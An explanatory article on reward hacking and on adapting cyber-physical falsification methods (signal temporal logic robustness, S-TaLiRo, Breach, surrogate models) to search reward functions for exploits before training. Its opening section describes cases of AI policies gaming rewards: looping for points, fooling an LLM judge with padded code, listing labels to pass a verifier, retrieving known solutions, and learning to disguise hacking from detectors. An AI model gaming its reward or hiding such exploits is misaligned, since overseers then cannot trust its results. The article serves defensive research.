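# Searching for reward exploits before training: falsification methods from cyber-physical systems testing

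## Reward functions as programs, and how policies exploit them

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a reward function scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward function is also software, so it can have bugs. These bugs have an unusual consequence, because training pushes behaviour towards whatever the faulty code rewards. An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward but fails to do what the designer intended, and researchers call learning such behaviour reward hacking.

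Engineers who test cars, aircraft controllers and other software-driven machines use a method called falsification to find faults in simulation. They express a requirement as a number that goes negative when the system violates the requirement, then use an optimizer to search for an input that makes the number negative. The same kind of search can look for exploits in a reward function before training.

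### The reinforcement learning loop

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as a boat's position and speed, and chooses an action. The policy is the rule it uses to choose, and is now often a neural network. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, the reward function returns a number, and the loop repeats. A trajectory is the record of states and actions over one run. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the state, so one policy can produce many trajectories from the same starting state.

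Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Most formulations weight early rewards more heavily than late ones, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $G$ is the discounted return. A point that arrives ten steps from now counts for 0.90 points with γ = 0.99 and 0.35 points with γ = 0.9.

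In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out that "someone must program" the reward functions an agent learns from. One of their examples is an agent that fetches coffee in a small simulated office with fragile decorations on the floor. The reward program tracks whether the agent has picked up the coffee. It gives one point when the agent delivers the coffee, and it ends the run with no reward if the agent steps on a decoration.

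The intended objective is to deliver coffee and leave the office intact. If the programmer had forgotten the clause about decorations, the program would still run and reward coffee delivery, and a reader might well find nothing wrong with it. But if the shortest route led across a vase, the agent would earn a higher discounted return by breaking the vase, because it would receive the point for coffee sooner. The reward function is a proxy for the intended objective, and training uses only the proxy.

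### The boat race

In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described the best-known exploit. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and put the game into an internal benchmark.

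The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment the targets reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, and the policy it produced was good at the task as the score defined it.

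*Specification Gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) traced the fault to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster than it would from a single reward at the end. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based scheme adds reward when some measure of the state, such as distance covered along the track, rises, and subtracts the same amount when it falls. Ignoring discounting, a boat that returns to where it started gains no shaping reward overall. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the targets came back after each hit and gave a reward every time.

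Suppose a loop yields one point every ten steps forever, while finishing takes 100 steps, gives a single bonus and ends the game. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 9.5 points, and finishing is better only if the bonus exceeds about 26. At γ = 0.9, the bonus must exceed roughly 20,000. A bonus of 50 would therefore make finishing the better choice at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9, and a designer could not tell this from the reward code alone.

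### Verifiers as the source of reward

Much of today's reinforcement learning trains language models. The model is the policy, a prompt sets the task, and the reward often comes from a verifier, a reward function that accepts or rejects an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers had commonly scored responses with a reward model, a neural network fitted to human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For school arithmetic problems, the function extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the answer key.

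*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its first-stage model, trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. An answer checker graded the mathematics, and for programming problems the team ran each response against predefined test cases. They did not use neural reward models in this stage because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training.

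Policies can also exploit rewards computed by a rule instead of a neural network. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a simple example, in which code passes every available test but fails on inputs that the tests omit. The paper also cites experiments on inductive reasoning, where a model sees labelled examples and must state the general rule behind them. Models trained with RLVR often listed the label of each example instead of stating the rule. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the response labelled the given examples correctly.

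Many tasks have no answer key. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that outside checkable domains, the reward is nearly always a proxy, such as a scoring rubric or a learned judge. The judge is often another language model, which a policy can learn to fool. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used its verifier as a training reward, with a language model judging the parts of an answer that could not be compared exactly. In search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. A check on answer style stopped this in later runs, but it was added only after a training run had revealed the exploit.

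How quickly an accepted wrong answer spreads depends on the training method. DeepSeek-R1 used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of answers, 64 in DeepSeekMath and 16 in DeepSeek-R1. The verifier scores all of them, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

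the distance of its reward $r_i$ from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the large groups to this design: an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with its peers for the same prompt.

Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If 8 of 16 answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 3.9. If all pass or all fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt provides no learning signal. The formula doesn't account for how an answer passed, so if fifteen honest attempts at a hard prompt fail and the sixteenth passes by a trick, the sixteenth still receives an advantage of about 3.9.

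The number of answers graded during training also matters. The first DeepSeek-R1 run graded 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers in total. A flaw that a tester's hundred hand-written cases miss has many more chances to turn up during such a run.

A rising reward curve will not reveal the flaw either. Moya and colleagues point out that the expected reward in RLVR is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose training moves a policy from 45% correct answers and 5% accepted errors to 40% and 30%. Reward rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while correctness falls. Moya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it sees every prompt, response and verdict. The record would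 look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Detecting an exploit therefore requires an oracle, meaning some independent judgement of correctness.

Ten years after the lagoon example, the behaviour persists in far more capable systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent cases, including an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. The audit evaluated a finished model, but during training, as Rogero observes, successful cheating also gets reinforced.

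### Checking the reward before training

Many developers wait for exploits to appear and then patch them. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) argues that this is getting harder because loopholes multiply as training environments grow more complex, and because a hack detector built into the reward can teach the policy to disguise its hacking. Finding exploits by training also takes a lot of compute. The paper's data set of 325 training runs took about 9,000 GPU hours, or some 28 GPU hours per run, for models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

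Researchers can instead examine the reward function before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) treats a verifier as a program that parses a response, extracts an answer, compares values, runs tests and enforces time limits. Any of those steps can go wrong. A mathematics checker might accept the first number anywhere in the response, or a code checker might take printed text as proof that a function works. Ray's method deliberately generates wrong answers and records which ones the verifier accepts.

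This search follows the same logic as falsification. *D4+* (2025), a study of adversarial driving manoeuvres, contrasts falsification with formal verification, which aims to certify that a system satisfies a property but often scales poorly to large systems. Falsification looks for a counterexample, a concrete case in which the system violates the property. One counterexample is enough to show that the property fails, but finding none doesn't prove that it holds. Ray notes that when a stricter verifier accepts none of the generated wrong answers, its false-positive rate is zero on those answers, but it may still accept other wrong answers.

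Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* describes testing as examining a subset of a program's possible executions, which means it can miss errors. To prove that a program has no errors, a sound analysis examines a superset, which includes every possible execution plus some that cannot occur, because the larger set is easier to describe. If the superset contains no error, neither does the program. If it does contain one, the error may be in an impossible execution and therefore a false alarm. Cousot explains that no algorithm can remove this trade-off between missed errors and false alarms in general, because non-trivial questions about the possible executions of arbitrary programs are undecidable.

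Suppose, for example, that the reward is $x(1-x)$, where $x$ can be any number from 0 to 1, and the designer needs to know that it never exceeds 0.5. The true maximum is 0.25. A search that tries a thousand values of $x$ finds nothing above 0.25, but it doesn't rule out a violation at the values it didn't try. Interval analysis, one of the simplest sound methods, replaces each quantity by its range. Both $x$ and $1-x$ lie between 0 and 1, so the analysis concludes only that their product lies between 0 and 1, and it raises a false alarm. Splitting the range of $x$ in the middle and analyzing each half separately fixes this. In each half, one factor is at most 0.5 and the other is at most 1, so the product never exceeds 0.5 for any $x$. The split doubles the work, and with hundreds of inputs instead of one, repeated splitting soon requires too much computation.

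For CoastRunners, it would have been useful to bound the score a boat can collect without crossing the finish line. No sound analysis could have proved that this score was low, because a boat could score highly by circling in the lagoon. A search would have exposed the fault as soon as it tried that path, and it would have produced a trajectory that anyone could replay.

Searches take little compute and can treat the reward function as a black box, which is a large advantage when part of that function is a language model. But a search may find exploits that no policy would find during training, and may miss the ones that training amplifies. This raises the questions of whether a search can predict what training will exploit, and what it misses that a proof would cover.

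## Falsification: turning a requirement into a number to minimise

### Control models too complex to verify

Falsification grew out of the practice among car and aircraft engineers of simulating a machine before they build it, which they do when designing its control software. A machine combined with its software in this way is called a cyber-physical system. In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan divide the simulation into three parts. The plant model describes the physics, such as an engine's response to fuel. The controller model contains the software, and the environment model covers outside influences such as the wind or the driver.

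These models can be large. In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) worked with a model of the air path in an experimental diesel engine. The model had more than 4,000 blocks, some containing arbitrary code, and ran in Simulink, the block-diagram software that much of the car industry uses for simulation. Requirements for such systems are often no more precise than "better fuel-efficiency", and engineers commonly check them by running simulations and looking at the curves.

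Ideally, a program would prove that the system can never enter a dangerous state. But most of these systems are hybrid, meaning that they combine continuous change with sudden switches. In a thermostat, for example, the temperature drifts continuously, and the heater switches on or off when the temperature crosses a threshold. The reachability problem asks whether a hybrid system can get from its permitted starting states to a given set of states, and no algorithm can answer it for every hybrid system. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan recount that reachability is decidable for machines whose only continuous variables are clocks running at the same rate, but becomes undecidable in general if even one clock can pause.

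Jin and colleagues point out that falsification has the same problem. If an algorithm could always find a violating input or correctly report that none exists, it could be given the requirement "never enter this set of states" and would then solve the reachability problem, which no algorithm can do.

Undecidability rules out only a method that works for every model, so it might still be possible to prove that a particular engine controller meets its requirement. But Jin and colleagues found that sound verification tools had not scaled to the control systems they studied, and Donzé (2020), in *BreachFlows*, considers formal verification impossible for all but the simplest cyber-physical systems. Simulators, however, can run almost any model. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, conclude that testing a system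 through its inputs and outputs alone is often the only feasible option for large systems. Falsification tests a system in this way against a formally stated requirement.

### Signal temporal logic

The usual language for these requirements is signal temporal logic (STL). A signal is a quantity that changes over time, such as speed. The smallest STL formula, called an atom, has the form $h(x(t)) \geq 0$, where $x(t)$ holds the values of all the signals at time $t$ and the function $h$ turns them into one number. For the condition "speed is at most 120", $h$ is 120 minus the speed.

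A formula is the constant "true", an atom $\mu$, or a formula built from smaller ones with one of three basic operators. "Not", written $\neg\varphi$, holds when $\varphi$ does not. "And", written $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$, holds when both formulas hold. "Until", written $\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]} \varphi_2$, holds when $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now and $\varphi_1$ holds up to that moment.

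Two more operators follow from these. "Eventually", $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$, means $\varphi$ holds at some moment in the window, and is short for $\text{true}\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$. "Always", $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$, means $\varphi$ holds throughout the window, or equivalently that "not $\varphi$" never holds in it.

Corso and colleagues give two examples. The requirement that a vehicle come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds is written $F_{[0,100]}(d_{\text{goal}} < 10)$. The requirement that two aircraft never be closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time is written $G\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100)$. Operators can also be nested. The formula $G_{[0,10]}F_{[1,3]}(x \geq 0)$ requires that, for every moment in the first ten seconds, $x$ is non-negative at some point one to three seconds later.

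### Robustness

An STL formula is either true or false of a trajectory, and that is too little information to guide a search. Robustness replaces the verdict with a margin. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan credit the idea to Fainekos and Pappas, who defined it for a related language called metric temporal logic, and to Donzé and Maler, who defined it for STL. The robustness $\rho(\varphi, x, t)$ of a formula at time $t$ follows from the robustness of its parts:

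$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu, x, t) &= h(x(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi, x, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, x, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2, x, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, x, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, x, t)\big) \\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi, x, t) &= \inf_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, x, t') \\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi, x, t) &= \sup_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, x, t') \\
\rho(\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]} \varphi_2, x, t) &= \sup_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2, x, t'),\ \inf_{t'' \in [t,\,t']} \rho(\varphi_1, x, t'')\Big)
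\end{aligned}$$

In practice, inf and sup are the minimum and maximum over a time window. An atom's robustness is the value of $h$, so a speed of 100 under a limit of 120 gives 20. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller margin, because both parts must hold. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

The rules for "not" and "and" together give the rule for "or", which is to take the larger margin. In the aircraft example, the robustness at a given moment is the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$. If two aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, the margins are −50 and 200, so the robustness is 200 and the aircraft are safe because of their vertical separation.

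"Until" is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a car is braking towards an obstacle. It must stay at least 10 metres away until its speed has dropped to 1 metre per second or less, which must happen between 2 and 4 seconds from now. Using one sample per second:

| Time (s) | Distance minus 10 | 1 minus speed | Smallest distance margin so far | Smaller of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 | −9 | 15.8 | outside window |
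| 1 | 7.3 | −6 | 7.3 | outside window |
| 2 | 2.3 | −2 | 2.3 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best moment in the window is at 3 seconds, so the robustness is 0.5 and the car meets the requirement.

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Authors differ on how to treat exactly zero. Because the rules only negate margins and pick the smallest or largest, changing every atom's margin by less than the size of the robustness, $|\rho|$, cannot change the verdict.

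### The search problem and a worked example

Let $M$ be the simulator, which takes an initial state $x_0$ and an input signal $u$ and returns a trajectory. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem:

$$\min_{x_0,\,u}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ M(x_0, u),\ 0\big)$$

The search can stop as soon as it finds a negative value, because the initial state and input that produced it are a counterexample. If the lowest value it finds is positive, a lower one may still exist, and Jin and colleagues note that no solver can guarantee finding the minimum of such a general problem.

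Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through an example with a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest and drives for 50 seconds. The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The requirement is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, or $G_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \leq 120)$. The rules for atoms and "always" give

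$$\rho = \inf_{t \in [0,20]} \big(120 - \text{speed}(t)\big) = 120 - \sup_{t \in [0,20]} \text{speed}(t),$$

which is the gap between the limit and the highest speed in the window.

A search chooses throttle values only at a few evenly spaced times, called control points, because it cannot choose one for each of infinitely many instants. A curve fills in the values between control points. This example has seven control points for the throttle, about 8.3 seconds apart, and three for the brake, at 0, 25 and 50 seconds. The initial state is fixed, so the search has ten numbers to choose.

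One candidate input has full throttle at the first three control points, zero throttle afterwards and no braking. The third point falls at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is falling at 20 seconds. The car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, for a robustness of about +0.42. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds. The robustness is about −0.21, so this input is a counterexample.

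A pass/fail test would treat the first input the same as one that leaves the car parked, because both satisfy the requirement. But the first input has a robustness of 0.42, while the parked car has 120, so an optimizer that favours low scores would keep the first input and try variations on it. Raising the fourth throttle value to 100 is the only change needed to violate the requirement, because the throttle then stays fully open until 25 seconds and the first 20 seconds are identical to those of the counterexample.

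### S-TaLiRo and Breach

Two Matlab toolboxes made this kind of search available for Simulink models. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) presented the first. Georgios Fainekos, who had helped to define robustness, was a co-author. The user supplies a Simulink model, a set of initial conditions, any constraints on the input signals and a requirement in metric temporal logic. A sampler proposes an input, Simulink runs it, and an analyser computes the robustness of the resulting trajectory. The sampler uses this number to choose the next input. If the toolbox finds a trajectory that violates the requirement, it returns it. If it runs out of time, it returns the least robust trajectory it has found, which may show the developer where to look next.

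In a demonstration, S-TaLiRo searched for a requirement violation in a simulated building with ten rooms and four heaters. The requirement was that no room should fall below its own minimum, set between 13 and 14.5 degrees. Each room could start anywhere between 17 and 18 degrees, and an input signal with four control points could vary between 1 and 2. The search therefore had to choose 14 numbers, ten of them initial temperatures. It found a violation with a robustness of −0.429.

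In metric temporal logic, each atom instead corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, and its score is the distance from the current state to the edge of that set. Jin and colleagues show that STL covers this as a special case, because $h$ can be that distance. *ARCH-COMP 2020* (Ernst et al., 2020), a report on a competition between falsification tools, describes S-TaLiRo as taking its requirements in STL.

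Alexandre Donzé's toolbox Breach could already compute robustness in 2011, but Annapureddy and colleagues noted that it could not yet falsify requirements on arbitrary Simulink models. Jin, Donzé and colleagues added this ability in 2013. In their version, the user supplies a model, an STL formula and a generator function, which turns a list of parameters into an input signal. For a signal that steps from one level to another, the parameters could be the step's height and timing. Breach draws several random sets of parameters, adjusts each one with a local optimizer to lower the robustness, and returns the lowest value it finds.

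Jin and colleagues used falsification partly to discover requirements nobody had written down. The user provides a template, such as "speed stays below $\pi_1$ and engine speed below $\pi_2$", and a program fills in the tightest limits that fit the simulations so far. Falsification then searches for a trajectory that breaks those limits. If it finds one, the program loosens the limits to fit the new trajectory, and the cycle repeats until a search finds no violation. On a transmission model similar to the one above, the final limits were 155 miles per hour and 4,858 revolutions per minute (rpm). On the diesel engine model, the same method uncovered a bug that a designer confirmed.

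Both toolboxes have since broadened. According to the research laboratory Verimag, Breach can also check recorded data against requirements and work with simulators other than Simulink. Donzé reports industrial use, particularly in the car industry. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) rebuilds S-TaLiRo's design in Python. It accepts any system that the user can wrap in a function, including an autopilot for small drones. It returns every input it tried with that input's robustness, and can stop at the first violation or keep looking for worse ones. Users can also replace robustness with any other cost or reward function.

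### How the choice of inputs limits the search

A search can only find violations among the inputs that its control points or generator function can produce. In the transmission example, the brake has control points at 0, 25 and 50 seconds, and the curve between two neighbouring points never rises above both of them. No choice of the ten numbers can produce a tap on the brake at 10 seconds. If that tap caused a gearbox fault, the search would miss it however long it ran.

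Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues measured this effect on a simplified rate detector in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*. The system violates its requirement if the input signal falls at a rate between 2.2 and 3.2 at some time between 5 and 7 seconds. S-TaLiRo found no violation in 2,000 simulations with either two or four control points. With eight, it found a violation after 17 simulations. A better optimizer would not have helped with two or four control points, because the signals were too coarse to produce the required drop at the right time. An engineer who saw only the result with four might have taken it as strong evidence that the detector was safe.

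Using many control points from the start makes the search space much larger. Allowing just five possible values for each of the ten numbers in the transmission example already gives almost 10 million combinations, and every extra control point multiplies that by five. Deshmukh and colleagues instead start with a coarse grid and refine it during the search. One of their rules adds a new control point in the middle of the largest gap between existing ones. On the rate detector, their tool SITAR started with three control points or fewer and found a violation after 206 simulations with one type of grid and 575 with another. Both are many more than 17, but the user didn't need to know in advance that eight points would be enough.

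They also prove that, with a suitable refinement rule, the probability of finding a violation approaches 1 as the numbers of refinements, restarts and local improvements grow without limit. The theorem applies only if some violation is robust, meaning that all sufficiently similar inputs also violate the requirement. It does not give a number of simulations after which a user can stop.

A falsifier can also choose the input during the simulation. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues, in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, observe that S-TaLiRo and Breach fix all the parameters before each run. Their method simulates a short stretch, estimates the robustness so far and picks the next input, extending whichever partial trajectories look promising. This requires a simulator that can restart from any intermediate state.

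A generator function can also exclude inputs deliberately. Jin and colleagues ruled out pressing the throttle and the brake together, which shrank the search space and kept the counterexamples closer to normal driving. The designer has to judge which exclusions are safe, since a real driver might press both pedals.

### Problems with the score

Even with a good choice of inputs, robustness can be a poor guide, partly because minimum and maximum are not smooth functions. The score in the transmission example depends only on the highest speed in the window, so accelerating harder at 5 seconds doesn't change it unless that raises the peak. When a small change to the input moves the worst moment from one time to another, the slope of the score can change abruptly. Optimizers that follow slopes can then go wrong, and most falsification tools use methods that don't need slopes.

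For those that do, researchers have developed smooth approximations. A common way to approximate the minimum of $n$ margins $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta a_i},$$

where a larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. Every margin now has some effect on the score, so the optimizer gets a usable slope. The approximation can get the sign wrong, however. For two margins of 0.42 each, it gives about 0.35 with $\beta = 10$ but −0.27 with $\beta = 1$, which would look like a violation. A tool that searches with the smooth score should therefore check any counterexample with the exact one.

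Another problem arises when a requirement combines signals with different scales. Jin and colleagues use the requirement that vehicle speed never exceeds 120 and engine speed never exceeds 4,500 rpm, whose robustness is the smaller of the two margins. If a trajectory peaks at a vehicle speed of 80 and an engine speed of 4,400 rpm, the margins are 40 and 100, so the score is 40. An optimizer will then favor inputs that raise the vehicle speed, even though it is a third below its limit and the engine speed is only about 2% below its own. An input that raised the engine speed to 4,450 rpm would be closer to a violation, but its score would not improve. If the two conditions are joined by "or", the score is the larger margin, and the signal with the larger numbers tends to determine it.

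The simplest remedy is to normalise, for example by dividing each margin by its limit. The margins above become 0.33 and 0.02, so the engine's margin now determines the score. The choice of divisor affects what the search looks for first, and Corso and colleagues caution that normalising by a variable's range requires knowing that range in advance. When the range is unknown, a tool can score each signal separately and learn which one is most worth minimising. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe a related approach used by the falsification tool ForeSee, which scores selected parts of the formula numerically and treats the rest as true or false.

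The third problem is that the score can be flat, so changing the input doesn't change the score and the optimizer has no direction to follow. This happens to a small extent even in the transmission example. The last two throttle control points, at 41.7 and 50 seconds, cannot affect the first 20 seconds, so two of the ten numbers don't influence the score.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested a much harder case. Eight of their model's nine inputs select its operating mode. The violation occurs only in a mode that requires four of these inputs to be above 90 and the other four below 10, on a scale from 0 to 100. A random choice satisfies all eight conditions once in 100 million tries. Moving one input from 50 to 80 brings it closer to its target, but the score doesn't change unless the mode does. S-TaLiRo found no violation in 3,000 simulations.

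When the score gives no direction, a search can fall back on random sampling. SITAR restarts from random points when it stops making progress, and it found a violation of this requirement in 233 simulations. The search was easier because the eight inputs were restricted to the values 0, 10, 90 and 100. A random choice from that grid is right about once in 65,000 tries, so either the local search helped a lot or the run was lucky. The paper argues that engineers can easily supply such values from their knowledge of the system. With an evenly spaced grid, SITAR still succeeded but needed 2,058 simulations.

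Jin and colleagues had a similar experience when they searched for the shortest time the transmission could stay in second gear. Because gears are discrete, the score was flat over large regions, so they turned off Breach's local optimizer and sampled uniformly at random. They found a stay of about a tenth of a second, whereas their search with S-TaLiRo had got no lower than 1.79 seconds. However, they suspected that the difference came from a parameter for the timing of the initial acceleration, which they had also added in Breach.

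The all-or-nothing verifiers used to train language models produce the same kind of flat score. An answer that almost passes and one that is far from passing both get 0, so an optimizer cannot use the score to choose which to improve.

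## Search methods and how many simulations they need

A single simulation of a complex machine can take hours, so researchers judge a search method mainly by how many simulations it needs to find a counterexample. The standard comparison is ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2017. Under the rules described in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The teams run their own tools and submit the inputs they found, and an organizer replays these to check that they violate the requirement. Teams choose how to build their input signals in the first version of the contest and must build them from steps in the second. The figures below come from the first version unless the text mentions steps.

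The organizers report how many of the ten runs succeeded and the mean number of simulations in the successful ones. This mean can be misleading because it leaves out the failed runs. On one requirement for the simulated car with automatic transmission, a tool called ARIsTEO averaged 24.4 simulations and random sampling averaged 74.4, but random sampling succeeded in all ten runs and ARIsTEO in only five. If ARIsTEO's failed runs used their full budget, it ran about 1,500 simulations for each counterexample it found.

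Simulation counts can also leave out preparation. Corso and colleagues report that in 2019 a tool called falsify needed only one simulation on some problems after it had been trained.

### Random sampling

Uniform random sampling draws each number in the input independently from its permitted range. It needs to know nothing except the ranges, and it ignores the score, so a flat score does it no harm. If a fraction $p$ of all inputs violates the requirement, the search needs $1/p$ simulations on average, and the chance of at least one violation in $N$ simulations is

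$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

One transmission requirement, AT2, limits the engine to 4,750 rpm in the first ten seconds. Random sampling needed 7.6 simulations on average to find a violation, so roughly one input in eight must violate the requirement. By contrast, ten runs of 1,500 random inputs found no violation of AT1, which limits the car's speed to 120. Even full throttle takes the car only 0.2 above that limit, so the violations lie in a small part of the input space.

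Random sampling also shows how noisy the competition's figures are. The standard deviation of the number of simulations it needs is about equal to the mean, so an average over ten runs has a standard error of nearly a third of the mean. A tool that beats random sampling by 30% on one requirement may have done so by chance.

### Methods that follow the score

Simulated annealing starts from one input and repeatedly tries a small random change. It keeps any change that lowers the robustness. If a change raises the robustness by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts high and gradually falls. With $T = 5$ it accepts a rise of 2 about 67% of the time, and with $T = 0.5$ about 2% of the time. Accepting rises early on lets the search escape a local minimum. Where the robustness is flat, $\Delta = 0$ for every change, so the method accepts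 them all and the search moves at random.

Small steps also waste simulations when violations are common. ATheNA, a competition tool based on simulated annealing, needed 220.7 simulations on AT2, about 29 times as many as random sampling.

The Nelder–Mead method keeps a small set of inputs, one more than the number of values it has to choose, and moves the worst of them. With two throttle values, the set is a triangle. Suppose its corners are (20, 20), (40, 20) and (20, 40), with robustness 60, 50 and 55. The method reflects the worst corner, (20, 20), which has the highest robustness, through the midpoint of the other two, which gives (40, 40). If the new point has a lower score, the method may stretch further in that direction. If it doesn't, the triangle shrinks. The method needs no slopes, which suits robustness, but it finds only a nearby minimum and usually has to restart from several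 places. Where the score is flat, the triangle shrinks around a point that is no better than any other. With ten values, the method needs eleven simulations before its first move, and it tends to get slower and less reliable as values are added.

The cross-entropy method draws inputs from a probability distribution. It might simulate 100 of them, then fit a new distribution to the ten with the lowest robustness. If the throttle values of those ten average 80 instead of 50, the next batch centres on 80. Each round needs a full batch of simulations. The distribution can also narrow too early around a few lucky inputs, and a single bell curve cannot cover two separate regions of violations. A close relative called CMA-ES also learns which values should change together. The tool ForeSee uses CMA-ES because, in its developers' experience, it outperforms other optimizers.

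### Methods that build a model

The methods described so far make little use of earlier simulations. Bayesian optimization uses all of them to fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process. For an untried input $x$, the model gives a predicted robustness $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. A common rule is to choose the input with the lowest value of $\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$ for the next simulation, where $\kappa$ sets how much the search favours unexplored regions. With $\kappa = 2$, an input with a predicted robustness of 20 and an uncertainty of 9 scores 2, so it is chosen over an input with a predicted robustness of 10 and an uncertainty of 2, which scores 6. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) is an early example that also adapts the shape of the input signals during the search.

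The model assumes that similar inputs have similar robustness, which is false where a gear change makes robustness jump. The computation needed to fit a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of simulations.

Two entries from the PSY-TaLiRo toolbox use Gaussian processes. On AT1, ConBO-LS never succeeded, while Part-X, which divides the input space into regions and models each one separately, succeeded in all ten runs with an average of 34.9 simulations. The comparison isn't quite fair, since ConBO-LS had to share one budget of 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission requirements. ConBO-LS did find AT2 violations in 9.7 simulations on average, but it samples 100 points before using its model to guide the search. The ten runs took about 97 simulations in total, so none of them got past those initial points.

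A Gaussian process models the score. A surrogate can instead model the machine, so that the search can run on the surrogate and use the real simulator only to check the result. The most successful surrogate tool in the competition is FReaK, which Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, introduced. It relies on the fact that a nonlinear system can become linear, or nearly so, when described with extra variables. Take a system that follows

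$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + x_k^2.$$

The squared term makes the system nonlinear. Adding $z = x^2$ as a third variable gives $z_{k+1} = 0.81\,z_k$ and $y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + z_k$, so every equation is linear. Real systems rarely become exactly linear this way, so FReaK uses up to 20 extra variables and fits an approximate linear model to simulation data.

FReaK first simulates a random input and fits its linear model to the result. It then computes the reachable set, which contains every state the model can reach with permitted inputs. A solver searches this set for the trajectory with the lowest robustness, and FReaK runs the corresponding input on the real simulator. If that input violates the requirement, the search ends. Otherwise FReaK adds the new data, refits the model and tries again. This suits AT1 well because solvers for linear problems tend to push values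 to the edge of their range, where the AT1 violations are.
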